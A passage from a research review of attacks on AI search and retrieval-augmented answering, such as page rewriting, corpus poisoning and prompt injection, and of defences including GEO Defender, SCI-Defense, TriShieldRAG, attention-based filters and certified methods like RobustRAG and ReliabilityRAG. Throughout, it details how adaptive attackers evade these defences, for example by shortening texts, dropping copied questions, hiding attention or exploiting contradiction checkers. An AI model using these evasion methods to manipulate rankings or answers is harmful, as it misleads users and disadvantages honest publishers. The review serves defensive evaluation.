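The researchers then increased the number of documents using the same method from one to ten. The average gain for these documents shrank steadily and approached zero once every document used the method. A benchmark in which only one seller rewrites its document may therefore overstate what that seller would gain once rivals adopt the method.

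However, the average gain shrinks partly because of arithmetic. In a complete ranking, one product can rise only if others fall, so the places gained and lost always add up to zero. If ten blender makers all rewrite their listings, their average gain must be zero, even if the rewriting moves the worst blender from tenth place to first. The experiment shows that rewriting brings no average gain when everyone does it, but it doesn't show that the ranking stays useful to shoppers.

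Martinez recommends testing with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents rewritten, and measuring the effect on the unaltered documents too. An honest seller who changes nothing could drop several places in the ranking, and an average over only the sellers who rewrite would not include that loss.

The competitors in *C-SEO Bench* also do not adapt. Each uses the assigned method once and makes no changes after seeing the result. Puerto and colleagues excluded malicious manipulation from their study and wrote that measuring robustness against it would require a separate adaptive evaluation.

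### The candidate list

A fixed list guarantees that the rewritten page reaches the language model. It also leaves out the effect of a better position in the list, which can be much larger than the effect of wording. In *C-SEO Bench*, placing a retail product first in GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised it by 2.77 places on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewrite. Martinez describes another experiment with 252,000 trials on six language models, in which relevance to the query and position had the most influence on which source a model cited first.

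Real candidate lists also change over time. In an audit that Martinez cites, 18% of the pages in Google's AI Overviews overlapped after two months, compared with 45% in ordinary results. A seller who tuned a page against one fixed set of rivals might soon face a different set.

*SAGEO Arena* tests what happens to a rewritten page on its way to the model. Kim and colleagues collected pages from Google for queries in nine subject areas. For each query, their system uses BM25, a standard word-matching formula, to pick the 100 best passages. A reranker then reduces these to ten, from which GPT-5-mini writes the answer. The researchers chose a page at random from those ten, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back in the collection and ran the query again.

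The researchers applied ten rewriting methods to the page's body text, to its structural fields (the title, headings, summary for search engines and machine-readable labels), or to both. The table shows averages over the ten methods, except in the last column, which shows results for a method they designed afterwards to suit each stage.

| Share of target pages | Before | Body text | Structural fields | Both | Designed for each stage |
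|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 at retrieval | 58% | 53% | 71% | 67% | 75% |
| In the top 10 after reranking | 100% | 84% | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 52% | 48% | 58% |

Rewriting the body text, which most GEO methods do, made pages less visible at every stage. In relative terms, it cut presence in the retrieval top 20 by 9%, presence in the top ten after reranking by 16% and citations by 6%. Some rewrites replaced the words people search for. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", which BM25 does not match to "eating". In shopping, every method lowered the citation rate.

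The retrieval loss depends heavily on BM25, which matches words. When Kim and colleagues used a retriever that compares meanings instead, the average loss fell from 9% to 2%. AutoGEO, a method that follows rules learned from an engine's citations, lost 36% with BM25 and 2% with the other retriever. Adding a retrieval stage to a benchmark therefore adds another fixed component that can distort the result.

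The 16% loss at reranking is harder to interpret because the experiment could not record a gain. Every target page was already in the top ten, so any change in the ranking could only push some of them out. In 5.8% of cases, the page slipped from tenth place to eleventh. A placebo edit, such as a harmless rewording of similar length, would show how much of the loss comes from simply editing the page.

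The targets also exclude pages that start outside the top ten. A manipulator with such a page risks nothing at this stage and might move it into the answer, but the experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

The body-text results also help explain why fixed-list studies can report success for the same kind of rewriting. A page outside the top ten cannot be cited, so the 47% of targets that were cited all came from the 84% that stayed in the top ten. Among those, the citation rate was 0.47/0.84, or about 56%, compared with 50% for all targets before rewriting. Measuring only the pages still in the list would therefore show an improvement, even though the overall rate fell from 50% to 47%. Some of that improvement may reflect which pages dropped out, since low-ranked pages were probably less likely to be cited even before rewriting.

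Leaving out retrieval can also make manipulation look less dangerous. Rewriting the structural fields raised the share of pages in the top 20 at retrieval from 58% to 71%, a gain that fixed-list tests can't measure. The method designed for each stage puts important names and numbers in those fields and states the main claim at the start of the body text. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%.

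Kim and colleagues designed this method after analysing why the earlier ones failed, then tested it in the same environment, so it may be partly fitted to that environment. But it also shows that publishers could do better than the poor average of the first ten methods. A manipulator who knew which stage was blocking a page could make the same kind of change.

A benchmark that uses only the original wording of each query may overstate how much visibility a page gains from being rewritten, because AI search engines often reword a query before searching. When Kim and colleagues reworded the queries, pages rewritten with eight of the methods lost visibility, and they lost more as the wording moved further from the original.

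### Whether the target deserved to rise

None of the three benchmarks measures whether a higher rank was justified. In *GEO-Bench*, each product is the target in turn, so a good blender that rises from third place to first adds as much to the score as a poor one that rises from ninth to seventh. A platform could lower that score by blocking accurate, useful rewrites while allowing some harmful ones.

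*SafeGEO* tests 22 kinds of attack on 600 recommendation cases in which the target products have known flaws, and measures whether assistants still make choices that serve the user. The attacks made assistants recommend flawed products more often. For informational answers, *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against ordinary-looking pages that spread misinformation, and measures how much each defence reduces the usefulness of the answers. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple defence built for the benchmark substantially reduced the misinformation with little loss of usefulness.

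## How do published defences hold up against attackers who know them?

The two filters in *GEO-Bench* were simple baselines. Other researchers have built defences specifically against manipulated pages and report much better results. Each defence looks for a signal that is more common in manipulated pages than in honest ones, such as traces of automated rewriting, persuasive structure or an unusually strong influence on the model's answer. An attacker who knows the signal will try to remove it, which weakens the attack only to the extent that the attack depends on that signal.

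### Traces of rewriting

GEO Defender, built by Li and colleagues, acts both when the engine selects pages and when it writes the answer. For selection, the researchers took a small open reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, left its weights unchanged and trained an add-on that corrects its scores. The software turns the scores of a query's ten candidate pages into shares that add up to 1. The correction for a page d is

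r(d) = log(share with the add-on / share without it)

If the add-on cuts a page's share from 0.30 to 0.10, then r(d) = log(1/3), or about −1.1. Training lowers r for rewritten pages relative to honest ones. It also penalizes any difference between the corrections for the original page and another relevant page, so that the add-on doesn't favour either.

GEO Defender gives the language model written rules to follow when it answers. A second model drafts them by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that cited it or wrongly dropped honest pages. Each rule describes warning signs, signs that a page may be honest, and when to use the page, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. The rules and the add-on came from the same 36 examples, made by rewriting one page for each of 12 queries in three ways.

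To test the defence, Li and colleagues built GEO-DefenseBench. They collected ten web pages for each of 88 other queries and rewrote one page per query with each of seven GEO methods, which gave 616 cases. The reranker passes five pages to the model, and an attack succeeds if the model's answer cites the rewritten page. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defence cut the success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%.

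A perplexity filter left the rate at 50.03%. It flagged a larger share of honest pages (252 of 5,544, or 4.5%) than of rewritten ones (15 of 616, or 2.4%). The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part of GEO Defender contributes. The last column compares the number of honest pages cited with the number cited when nobody has rewritten a page.

| Defence | Attack success | Honest pages cited |
|---|---|---|
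| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both parts | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker provided most of the protection, with little apparent downside. The written rules also stopped most attacks, but they made the model more reluctant to cite honest pages. The last column counts total citations, so it doesn't show when an answer replaces one honest page with another. GPT-5.5 compared defended answers with answers written from unaltered pages, and judged about a quarter of the defended answers worse and about a quarter better.

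The starting figure of 50.32% does not show how much the rewriting achieved. The ordinary reranker put the rewritten page in the top five in 345 of the 616 cases, or 56%, and a page picked at random from ten would be there half the time. Li and colleagues give no citation rate for the same page before the rewriting, because they used the answers written from unaltered pages only to measure honest citations and answer quality. If that rate was 45%, the rewriting added about five percentage points and the defence removed 44. GEO Defender would then be pushing the page far below its original position instead of restoring it. An honest shop that used the same rewriting software would lose far more than it had gained.

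### Unseen methods and adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues developed GEO Defender using three of the seven rewriting methods and held back the other four for testing. It did about as well on two of the unseen methods as on the three it had learned from, but its results on the other two varied more between models. The defence had therefore learned something more general than the patterns of the three methods used to develop it.

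The four unseen methods are still fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones, because their designers did not know about GEO Defender and the programs received no feedback from it. All seven methods also aim to make a page resemble content that language models tend to cite, so their rewrites may share traits that a reranker can learn from any of them.

The existing results could show more about how a persistent seller would fare, even without new attacks. On GPT-5.5, a success rate of 5.03% means 31 successes in 616 cases, with each of the 88 pages tested once with each of seven methods. A seller who tried all seven methods could therefore have succeeded with as few as five pages (6%), if the successes were concentrated on the same pages, or as many as 31 (35%), if each was on a different page. The published rates by method and model don't show where in this range the true figure lies.

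A stronger test would let the attacker practise against a copy of the defence. Li and colleagues have released their code, the underlying reranker is open, and 36 examples were enough to train the add-on. A seller could train a similar add-on and discard every rewrite it demotes. The written rules may also be easy to imitate. When the researchers gave one model the rules developed with another, the attack success rate stayed between 4.06% and 9.09%. This makes the defence easier to deploy, but it also suggests that rules an attacker developed independently would resemble the defender's.

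Li and colleagues did not run such a test, so nobody knows how much of the reduction would survive. If the reranker penalizes the same features that make a model cite a page, an attacker would have to give up some visibility to evade it. If it has instead learned to detect incidental habits of rewriting programs, such as a typical way of opening a paragraph, an attacker could evade it while losing almost no visibility.

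### Persuasive structure

*SCI-Defense* presents a filter for listings written to persuade the ranking model instead of describing the product. A language model reads each listing and scores five persuasive devices from 0 to 1: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and reasoning that leads step by step to a purchase. For each device, the model's instructions describe an ordinary use that should score low, such as mentioning one safety certification, and a manipulative use that should score high.

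If m is the highest of the five scores, the combined score is

S = max(weighted average of the five, 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65))

where the second term applies only when m is at least 0.65. The filter moves any listing with S of at least 0.55 to the bottom of the ranking. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so a listing whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets 0.53 from the second term and usually passes, while one with a device at 0.8 gets 0.59 and fails. Two smaller checks look for gibberish and for exaggerated relevance to the query, but they added nothing to the detection of the main attacks.

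Those attacks were 1,152 arguments and reviews written by CORE, Jin and colleagues' optimizer. The filter caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web pages it caught 50.0% of the arguments and 77.1% of the reviews, lower rates than on Amazon products.

A simple length limit did nearly as well as the filter. CORE writes long texts, and the median attacked listing had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for an honest one. Flagging every listing over 3,437 characters caught 87.2% of the arguments and 80.2% of the reviews, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The filter's developers therefore shortened the attacks to the length of ordinary listings, as a seller who knew about a length limit might do. They also tried rewriting styles and short promotional additions that do not come from CORE. The table counts an attack as successful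 if it moved a product into the top three.

| Attack | Attempts | Successful without a filter | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE arguments | 576 | 177 | 160 |
| CORE reviews | 576 | 290 | 289 |
| CORE texts cut to ordinary length | 1,440 | 197 | 25 |
| Invented quotations | 480 | 10 | 9 |
| Authoritative tone | 480 | 12 | 0 |
| Added statistics | 480 | 11 | 0 |
| Stuffing with search terms | 120 | 14 | 3 |
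| Listing every possible use | 120 | 6 | 0 |

The filter blocked 96% of the successful full-length attacks but only 13% of the successful shortened ones. But shortening also weakened the attacks. On Amazon, the full-length texts moved 46% of products into the top three without the filter, while the best of the three shortening methods moved 14% there despite it. Sellers who switched to that method would therefore keep about a third of their original success, whereas the test with fixed attacks suggests they would keep almost none.

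This is a lower bound on what they could keep, because the researchers cut existing texts instead of letting CORE search for the best short text or respond to the judge's scores. A seller could do both, since the paper includes the judge's full instructions and anyone can query the judge model.

The scoring rule leaves plenty of room for evasion. A listing can score 0.7 on any three of the five devices and still pass, because the weighted average is then at most 0.455 and the second term is 0.53, both below the threshold. Roughly half of the CORE attacks had a highest score of exactly 0.8, one step on the judge's scale from passing. CORE optimized only for rank, so nothing in its objective kept scores below that level. An adaptive test would mainly establish whether slightly milder versions rank as well, but the developers leave a full one to future work.

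The filter's developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The paper lists TopCited.ai, the GEO platform that grew out of the lab's work on CORE, among its affiliations and reports that the platform already uses the filter. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the listings. This may have made the attacks easier to recognize, although a GPT-4o judge gave similar results on a smaller sample. Most of the evidence against the filter comes from the same paper, which reports the filter's failures in detail and discloses that the developers changed the design once after seeing test results.

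### How many flags are correct?

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pages are manipulated and a filter catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 6%, it also flags 594 of the 9,900 honest pages. Only 95 of the 689 flags are then correct, or about 14%. With a rate of 1%, it flags 99 honest pages, and about 49% of its flags are correct. In general,

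share of flags that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of pages that are manipulated, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. If a tenth of all pages were manipulated, the filter with 1% false positives would be right in about 91% of its flags. The same filter could therefore suit a product category full of spam and do more harm than good in a clean one.

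Adaptive attackers make this worse for honest publishers, even though the false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose sellers learn to evade the filter, so that it catches only 13 of the 100 manipulated pages. It still flags 99 honest pages, so only 12% of its flags are correct.

The filter in *SCI-Defense* records which device triggered it, so a seller can see why a listing was flagged and appeal. *SCI-Defense* compared the filter with two measures applied to every listing, paraphrasing the text and cutting it to 500 characters. On 240 attacks, these pushed 4.0% and 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, respectively, while the filter pushed out 0.6%. The filter was also tested on honest changes of style, such as simpler wording and better flow, and flagged 1.7% of them. GEO-DefenseBench lacks this kind of check.

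Paraphrasing does not need to recognize an attack, so an attacker cannot avoid it simply by hiding a signal. Among 51 successful rewrites that added quotations, citations, statistics, keywords or a confident tone, paraphrasing blocked 35 and the filter blocked 10. But paraphrasing also cancelled 30 of 44 honest style improvements that had reached the top three, while the filter cancelled none. A platform that paraphrases everything therefore gives up some of the benefit of good writing.

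### Copied questions and agreement between sources

Defences against corpus poisoning usually protect systems that answer factual questions, where the attacker plants documents containing a false answer. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined three layers of protection, hoping that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. They first tested it on PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants five documents for each question. Each document opens with the exact question, so that the search finds it, and continues with a passage supporting a wrong answer.

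The first layer examines documents one at a time and blocks any with a suspicion score of at least 0.5. A document gets 0.5 for containing the exact question, 0.4 for being short and including a question-like sentence, and 0.3 for stock phrases such as "verified records". Other parts of the score measure repetition and unusual content. Every PoisonedRAG document scored exactly 0.5, all of it for containing the question.

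The researchers evaded this layer by leaving out the question and giving each document an ordinary title taken from its own text. They did not change the false passage, query the system or run any optimization. All 500 documents they tested passed. The table shows how often the system then gave the attacker's answer to 100 questions from each of two datasets.

| | Natural Questions, original attack | Natural Questions, adapted attack | HotpotQA, original attack | HotpotQA, adapted attack |
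|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| All three layers | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

The defended system did no better than the undefended one against the adapted attack. It did six points worse on Natural Questions, which Mohanty and colleagues attribute to later layers discarding legitimate documents. That difference did not recur on HotpotQA, so the evidence that the defence fails to protect the system is stronger than the evidence that it makes results worse.

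Comparing the two rows within a column slightly understates what the defence achieved, because an attacker facing an undefended system would use the original attack. On Natural Questions, the best attack tested succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 62% with it. The first layer did help, because leaving out the question made the attack weaker. On HotpotQA, the best attack's success rate fell by only four percentage points.

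The second layer failed for a reason that also applies to AI search. It gives each retrieved document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

One defence drops retrieved documents that score below 0.35. The score depends on agreement, which measures how many words a document shares with the other retrieved documents. Planted documents all support the same claim, so once there are enough of them, they agree with one another more than the honest documents do. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to happen when half of the retrieved documents were planted. They found that it happened when 21% were planted on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

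In the experiment, this layer failed even with information that no real engine would have. The software labelled planted documents as poisoned, so they received a source score of 0.1 instead of the neutral 0.5 given to ordinary documents. This lowered their trust by 0.18.

In the third layer, three language models from different companies answer the question, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they disagree, it removes the least trusted third of the documents and tries once more. The models all read the same documents, however, so they tend to make the same mistake. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the number of planted documents among the five that the models read:

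| Planted documents | Attacker's answer given | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

Agreement was highest when every document was false. The retry did the most damage when there was no attack. The models sometimes worded the same correct answer differently, and the system treated this as disagreement, so it discarded a legitimate document for 11 of the 100 questions. The vote also requires three to six model calls per answer instead of one.

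The promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced already produces this kind of false agreement, and an engine that treats repetition across several pages as evidence would favour the network's claims. In practice, TriShieldRAG's first layer detected only word-for-word copies of the user's question, which such a network would have no reason to include.

Two other defences, TrustRAG and GRADA, also compare retrieved documents with one another. TrustRAG groups them by similarity of meaning to find suspicious clusters, then asks the language model to resolve inconsistencies. GRADA reranks documents by their relations to one another. Mohanty and colleagues argue that TrustRAG relies on a signal the attacker controls, because attackers write planted documents to be close in meaning to the query. The researchers based this criticism on TrustRAG's design and did not attack either system. RobustRAG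 reduces the problem of shared context by having the model answer from each document separately before combining the answers.

### Unusual influence on the answer

A planted page that changes an answer despite nine honest pages must have had an unusually strong influence on the model. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) look for that influence in the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. They add up the weights on each retrieved passage as the model writes its answer, then express each sum as a percentage of the total for all passages.

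If ten passages each receive 10%, the variance of these percentages is zero. If one passage receives 10 + x percent and the others share the rest equally, the variance is

(x² + 9 × (x/9)²) / 10 = x²/9

The filter removes the passage with the most attention whenever the variance exceeds 26.2. In this simplified case, a planted passage can receive about a quarter of all attention before the filter removes it. The researchers limit the filter to removing as many passages as an attacker might control, which was one in ten in the main tests.

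The filter worked well against most existing attacks. On Llama 2, for example, planted instructions succeeded for 88.2% of questions about recent news without a defence, and for 1.6% to 5.0% with the filter, depending on how many words in each passage it counted. The filter worked less well on a small DeepSeek model, where the success rate of the same kind of attack on Natural Questions fell only from 33.0% to between 19.3% and 29.3%.

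Choudhary and colleagues reported that the filter lowered accuracy by four to six percent on average when there was no attack. On one multiple-choice set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.2% to about 59%. Some loss is expected because the researchers set the threshold at one standard deviation above the average variance for honest passages. If those variances were normally distributed, the filter would remove a passage from about one in six sets that contained nothing false. The researchers accepted this because losing one honest passage seldom changes an answer that several other passages support.

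They also attacked their own filter. Starting from a planted passage that already worked, a program repeatedly changed its wording to reduce

loss = error in producing the attacker's answer + 0.1 × variance of attention

The first term keeps the attack effective and the second hides it from the filter. The two conflict because the words that attract the most attention are usually those that state the false answer. Deleting them hides the passage but weakens the attack, so the program has to find replacements that imply the answer while attracting less attention.

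The researchers tried two versions of this attack on two models and three sets of questions. Success rates ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22%. Each rate comes from only 20 questions, so the highest rate, 35%, represents seven successes and has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%. The researchers also favoured questions on which an earlier attack had worked without a defence, so these rates can't be compared with those for all 100 questions. With the Mistral model on Natural Questions, the original PoisonedRAG attack had succeeded on only about 9% of questions without a filter. Seven successes in 20 selected questions may therefore be a large share of what was possible.

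Attention took the most computing time to hide of the signals tested here. The attack that hid it took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question, about 1,000 times as long as the ordinary attack. It also required access to the model, the exact question and the honest passages that the system would retrieve. But a few hours of computing would be a small expense for an attacker targeting a query that thousands of shoppers ask. The need for access to the model may not stop attackers either. GPT-4o's attention weights are not accessible, so the researchers measured attention on Mistral-7B, which an attacker could also download.

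The filter is harder to apply to product rankings than to factual questions. It assumes that honest passages agree on the right answer and that at least two of them support it. Ten manufacturers' pages for ten blenders do not agree, because each promotes its own product. An answer that recommends one blender will draw most on that blender's page, whether or not anyone manipulated it. The filter might therefore remove the best blender's page. Choudhary and colleagues tested only question answering, so the size of this problem is unknown.

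## Can a defence be guaranteed against attacks nobody has tried?

Researchers tested the defences in the previous section against specific attacks, so a cleverer attack could always overturn their results. Certified robustness is a proof that a defence withstands every attack within a stated limit, such as one corrupted page in ten, including attacks nobody has tried. The proof holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. It does not cover an attacker who exceeds the limit, so its value depends on how realistic the limit is.

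### Answering from each page separately

An AI search engine usually puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, where a single page can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the defence mentioned earlier. The model answers from each page separately, so a corrupted page can spoil only the answer drawn from it. The attacker may write anything on the corrupted pages, place them anywhere in the ranking, and know the question and the model's weights.

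When the possible answers are fixed in advance, RobustRAG takes a vote among the retrieved pages. Suppose a shopper asks whether blender A or blender B has the larger jug, and the engine retrieves ten honest pages. The pages ranked third and sixth wrongly name B, and the other eight name A. Each page the attacker adds pushes out the lowest-ranked honest page and adds a vote for B.

| Corrupted pages | Votes for A | Honest votes for B | Attacker's votes for B | Result |
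|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | A wins 8–2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | A wins 7–3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A wins 6–4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | tie |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | B wins 6–4 |

Whatever the corrupted pages contain, the answer is safe as long as A's lead among the remaining honest pages is larger than the number of corrupted pages. With two corrupted pages the lead is 4, which is enough, but with three it falls to 3, which is not.

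Even if all ten honest pages named A, the vote would be reliable with at most four of them corrupted, because five would produce a tie. A better way of counting would not help much, because five false pages can look just like five honest ones except for the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not tell from the pages alone which to believe.

Most answers are free text, so a program cannot simply count them. In one version of RobustRAG, a program extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. With ten answers, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least two. The model then answers the question from these keywords without seeing the pages again. If one page is corrupted, the attacker cannot remove a keyword that appears in at least two of the other nine answers or add one that appears in none of them. The attacker can only decide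 whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly one of the nine. To certify a question, the researchers run the model on every combination of keywords the attacker could produce and record the worst result. If there are too many combinations to check, they count the question as unprotected.

They tested this version with the model Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, about the same as the undefended model's 69%. The researchers proved that, for 38% of the questions, the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put on one page in ten. When they attacked with prompt injection, 72% of the answers were correct. The worst possible attack using one page would therefore leave accuracy between 38% and 72%, and the test with a fixed attack gives only the upper figure.

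The 38% applies to a set of test questions. An engine can't certify a live answer this way, because the calculation requires the honest pages and the correct answer, and an engine handling a shopper's query isn't told which pages are honest.

Answering from the pages separately took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as answering once from all of them. A second version of RobustRAG, which combines the model's probabilities for each next word, lowered accuracy on the news questions from 69% to 62%. Putting the pages into groups of three removed this loss but reduced the share of questions the researchers could certify, because one corrupted page then spoils a larger share of the answers.

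### Keeping sources that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but uses these answers to decide which pages to keep. A smaller language model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages, on the assumption that manipulators find it harder to reach the top of a search ranking. The main model writes the final answer from the chosen pages.

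With 20 pages there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. For longer lists, the software draws 20 samples of two pages each, favouring higher-ranked pages, and checks the resulting answers for contradictions.

The main theorem covers the version without sampling. Let k be the number of pages, of which the attacker controls at most a fifth, and let m be the number of honest pages. The contradiction checker can make two kinds of error. It wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers with probability at most ε₁, and it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer with probability at most ε₂. If

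ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ) × e × m)

for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, then for large enough k

Pr(no malicious page is kept) ≥ 1 − e^(−O(k))

so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The theorem gives no definite probability for a list of ten.

The conditions on the checker are strict. With ten pages, two of them malicious, and μ = 1/4, the checker may report false contradictions in at most about 3% of honest pairs and miss at most about 23% of real contradictions. With 100 pages, the limit on false contradictions falls to about 0.3%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure the two error rates separately, so they can't show that the checker meets the conditions.

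The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but an attacker can undermine this assumption. If the checker misreads a certain wording when comparing it with one honest answer, it will probably misread it again when comparing it with others that say the same thing.

The theorem's k counts only the relevant pages among those retrieved. In the news questions, only 26% of the retrieved pages contained the correct answer word for word. If a list of ten had only three useful honest pages, one malicious page would make up a quarter of the relevant pages, above the theorem's limit of a fifth.

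The defence did well in experiments despite these gaps. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one of which contained an injected instruction. The news columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the biography columns give a score out of 100 from a language-model judge.

| Defence | News, no attack | News, top page attacked | News, last page attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top page attacked | Biographies, last page attacked |
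|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The news set has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. ReliabilityRAG has a clearer advantage on the biographies. RobustRAG has to reconstruct several sentences from a list of keywords, while ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole pages. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question instead of 0.17. With sampling from 50 pages, it took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25.

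### An attack on the contradiction checker

Shen and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. If honest pages give the answer A and the attacker wants B, a page that leads the model to answer "A or B" rarely seems to contradict the others. They tested this attack on the news questions, using Mistral-7B and sampling from 50 pages, and repeated each test five times.

| | Ordinary injection | Attack on the checker |
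|---|---|---|
| Malicious top page kept by the filter | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers, top page attacked | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Correct answers, last page attacked | 71.8% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers with no defence, last page attacked | 9.2% | 33.4% |

The malicious page got through the filter more often but did no more damage. When the model read "A or B" alongside honest pages that gave A, it often answered A. The attack was also weaker against an undefended model, at least when the malicious page was low in the list. Attackers therefore face a trade-off in evading this filter, as they did when they tried to hide from the attention filter that Choudhary and colleagues built.

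This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers tested one hand-designed attack on one model and didn't use a program to improve the attack. They also measured only whether the answer was correct. If an answer of "A or B" names a seller's blender alongside the market leader, the seller benefits even though the attack may have failed by this measure.

Shen and colleagues describe another possible attack that they did not test. A page could lead the model to a harmless answer when read alone, but to a different one when read with other pages. Their theorem assumes that this does not happen. The keyword version of RobustRAG avoids the problem because its model reads each page separately.

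### Cheap pages under many names

All these guarantees hold only if the number of corrupted pages stays within a limit, but they don't enforce that limit. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic because they trust the search engine to keep most manipulated pages out. A manipulator can try to exceed the limit by publishing under many names (a Sybil attack).

Suppose a promotional network wrote a fifth of the pages that match a query, and the engine picks ten of them at random. The chance that at least three come from the network is about 32%, and three were enough to end the guarantee in the jug example. If the network wrote a tenth of the pages, the chance would be about 7%. These chances could be higher if the network wrote its pages for that particular query.

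An engine could count publishers instead of pages, but it would need to know who is behind each page. One vote per account would barely restrain a network with as many accounts as the one Tang and colleagues traced, while one vote per platform would give thousands of honest reviewers a single vote between them. The guarantee still makes the attacker's job harder. In the jug example, a manipulator has to plant four pages to make B win, whereas a single injected page may be enough to mislead an undefended model.

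More recent defences still depend on honest pages being in the majority. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts, converts each into a vector representing its meaning, and finds a tight cluster containing more than half of the vectors. The proof requires most combinations to be free of corrupted text. Ten pages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two pages are corrupted but only 21 if three are. A version that uses pairs therefore tolerates two corrupted pages out of ten. The theorem limits how far the combined vector can move, but does not directly limit how the answer can change. The paper focuses on false passages, not prompt injection.

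*RAGSentinel* (2026) detects poisoned documents as outliers, and its guarantee also depends on an honest majority. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters but offers no certificate, and warns that honest documents that agree closely can resemble a coordinated attack. An engine that penalizes agreement to stop promotional networks may therefore also remove independent reviews that reach the same conclusion.

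### When honest pages disagree

The query "best budget blender" has no single correct answer, unlike a question about the size of a jug. Manufacturers' pages that each promote their own product are a problem for the attention filter, and also for voting, where every blender gets one vote and none has a lead to protect. ReliabilityRAG's checker might treat every pair of these recommendations as contradictory. The largest consistent set would then be a single page, and the tie-breaking rule would choose the one already ranked first.

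If the pages make compatible claims, the filter has the opposite problem and keeps them all. For example, one page may call its blender quiet while another calls its own durable, and the two claims don't conflict. A truthful but slanted rewrite also gets through, because leaving out a blender's faults contradicts no other page. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must diverge from the honest pages to have any effect, which is plausible for a false fact but not for selective praise. They acknowledge that their method may not suit questions with several valid answers.

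A platform could instead guarantee that no single page will change its recommendation. But this would protect bad recommendations as well as good ones, and it would also restrict honest publishers. If only one laboratory discovers that a popular blender overheats, a rule that discards anything found in fewer than two answers will discard the warning.

Favouring higher-ranked pages is also risky because a manipulator may already have reached the top. In the sampling test with Mistral-7B, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in about 22% of responses when the malicious page ranked first of 50, and in about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better when the malicious page ranked first, because it gives every page the same weight.

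Shen and colleagues also reordered Google's results, because these contained shortened excerpts, using a model that scores how well each text fits the question. Publishers can influence such a score by rewriting their text, as the optimizers described earlier do. The researchers chose the malicious page's position, so the tests do not show how hard it would be for a manipulator to reach first place.

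### Guarantees for the ranking itself

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) certifies the order of the results instead of the answer. Its method, CertDR, aims to prove that no document outside the top K can enter it, even if the document's author replaces every word with a synonym.

CertDR makes many copies of each document, replaces words in them at random with close synonyms, and averages the ranking model's scores. Swapping one word for a synonym changes the average only a little, because the random replacements for the two words largely overlap. The largest possible rise in a document's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

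o = 1 − (product of the overlaps for all its words)

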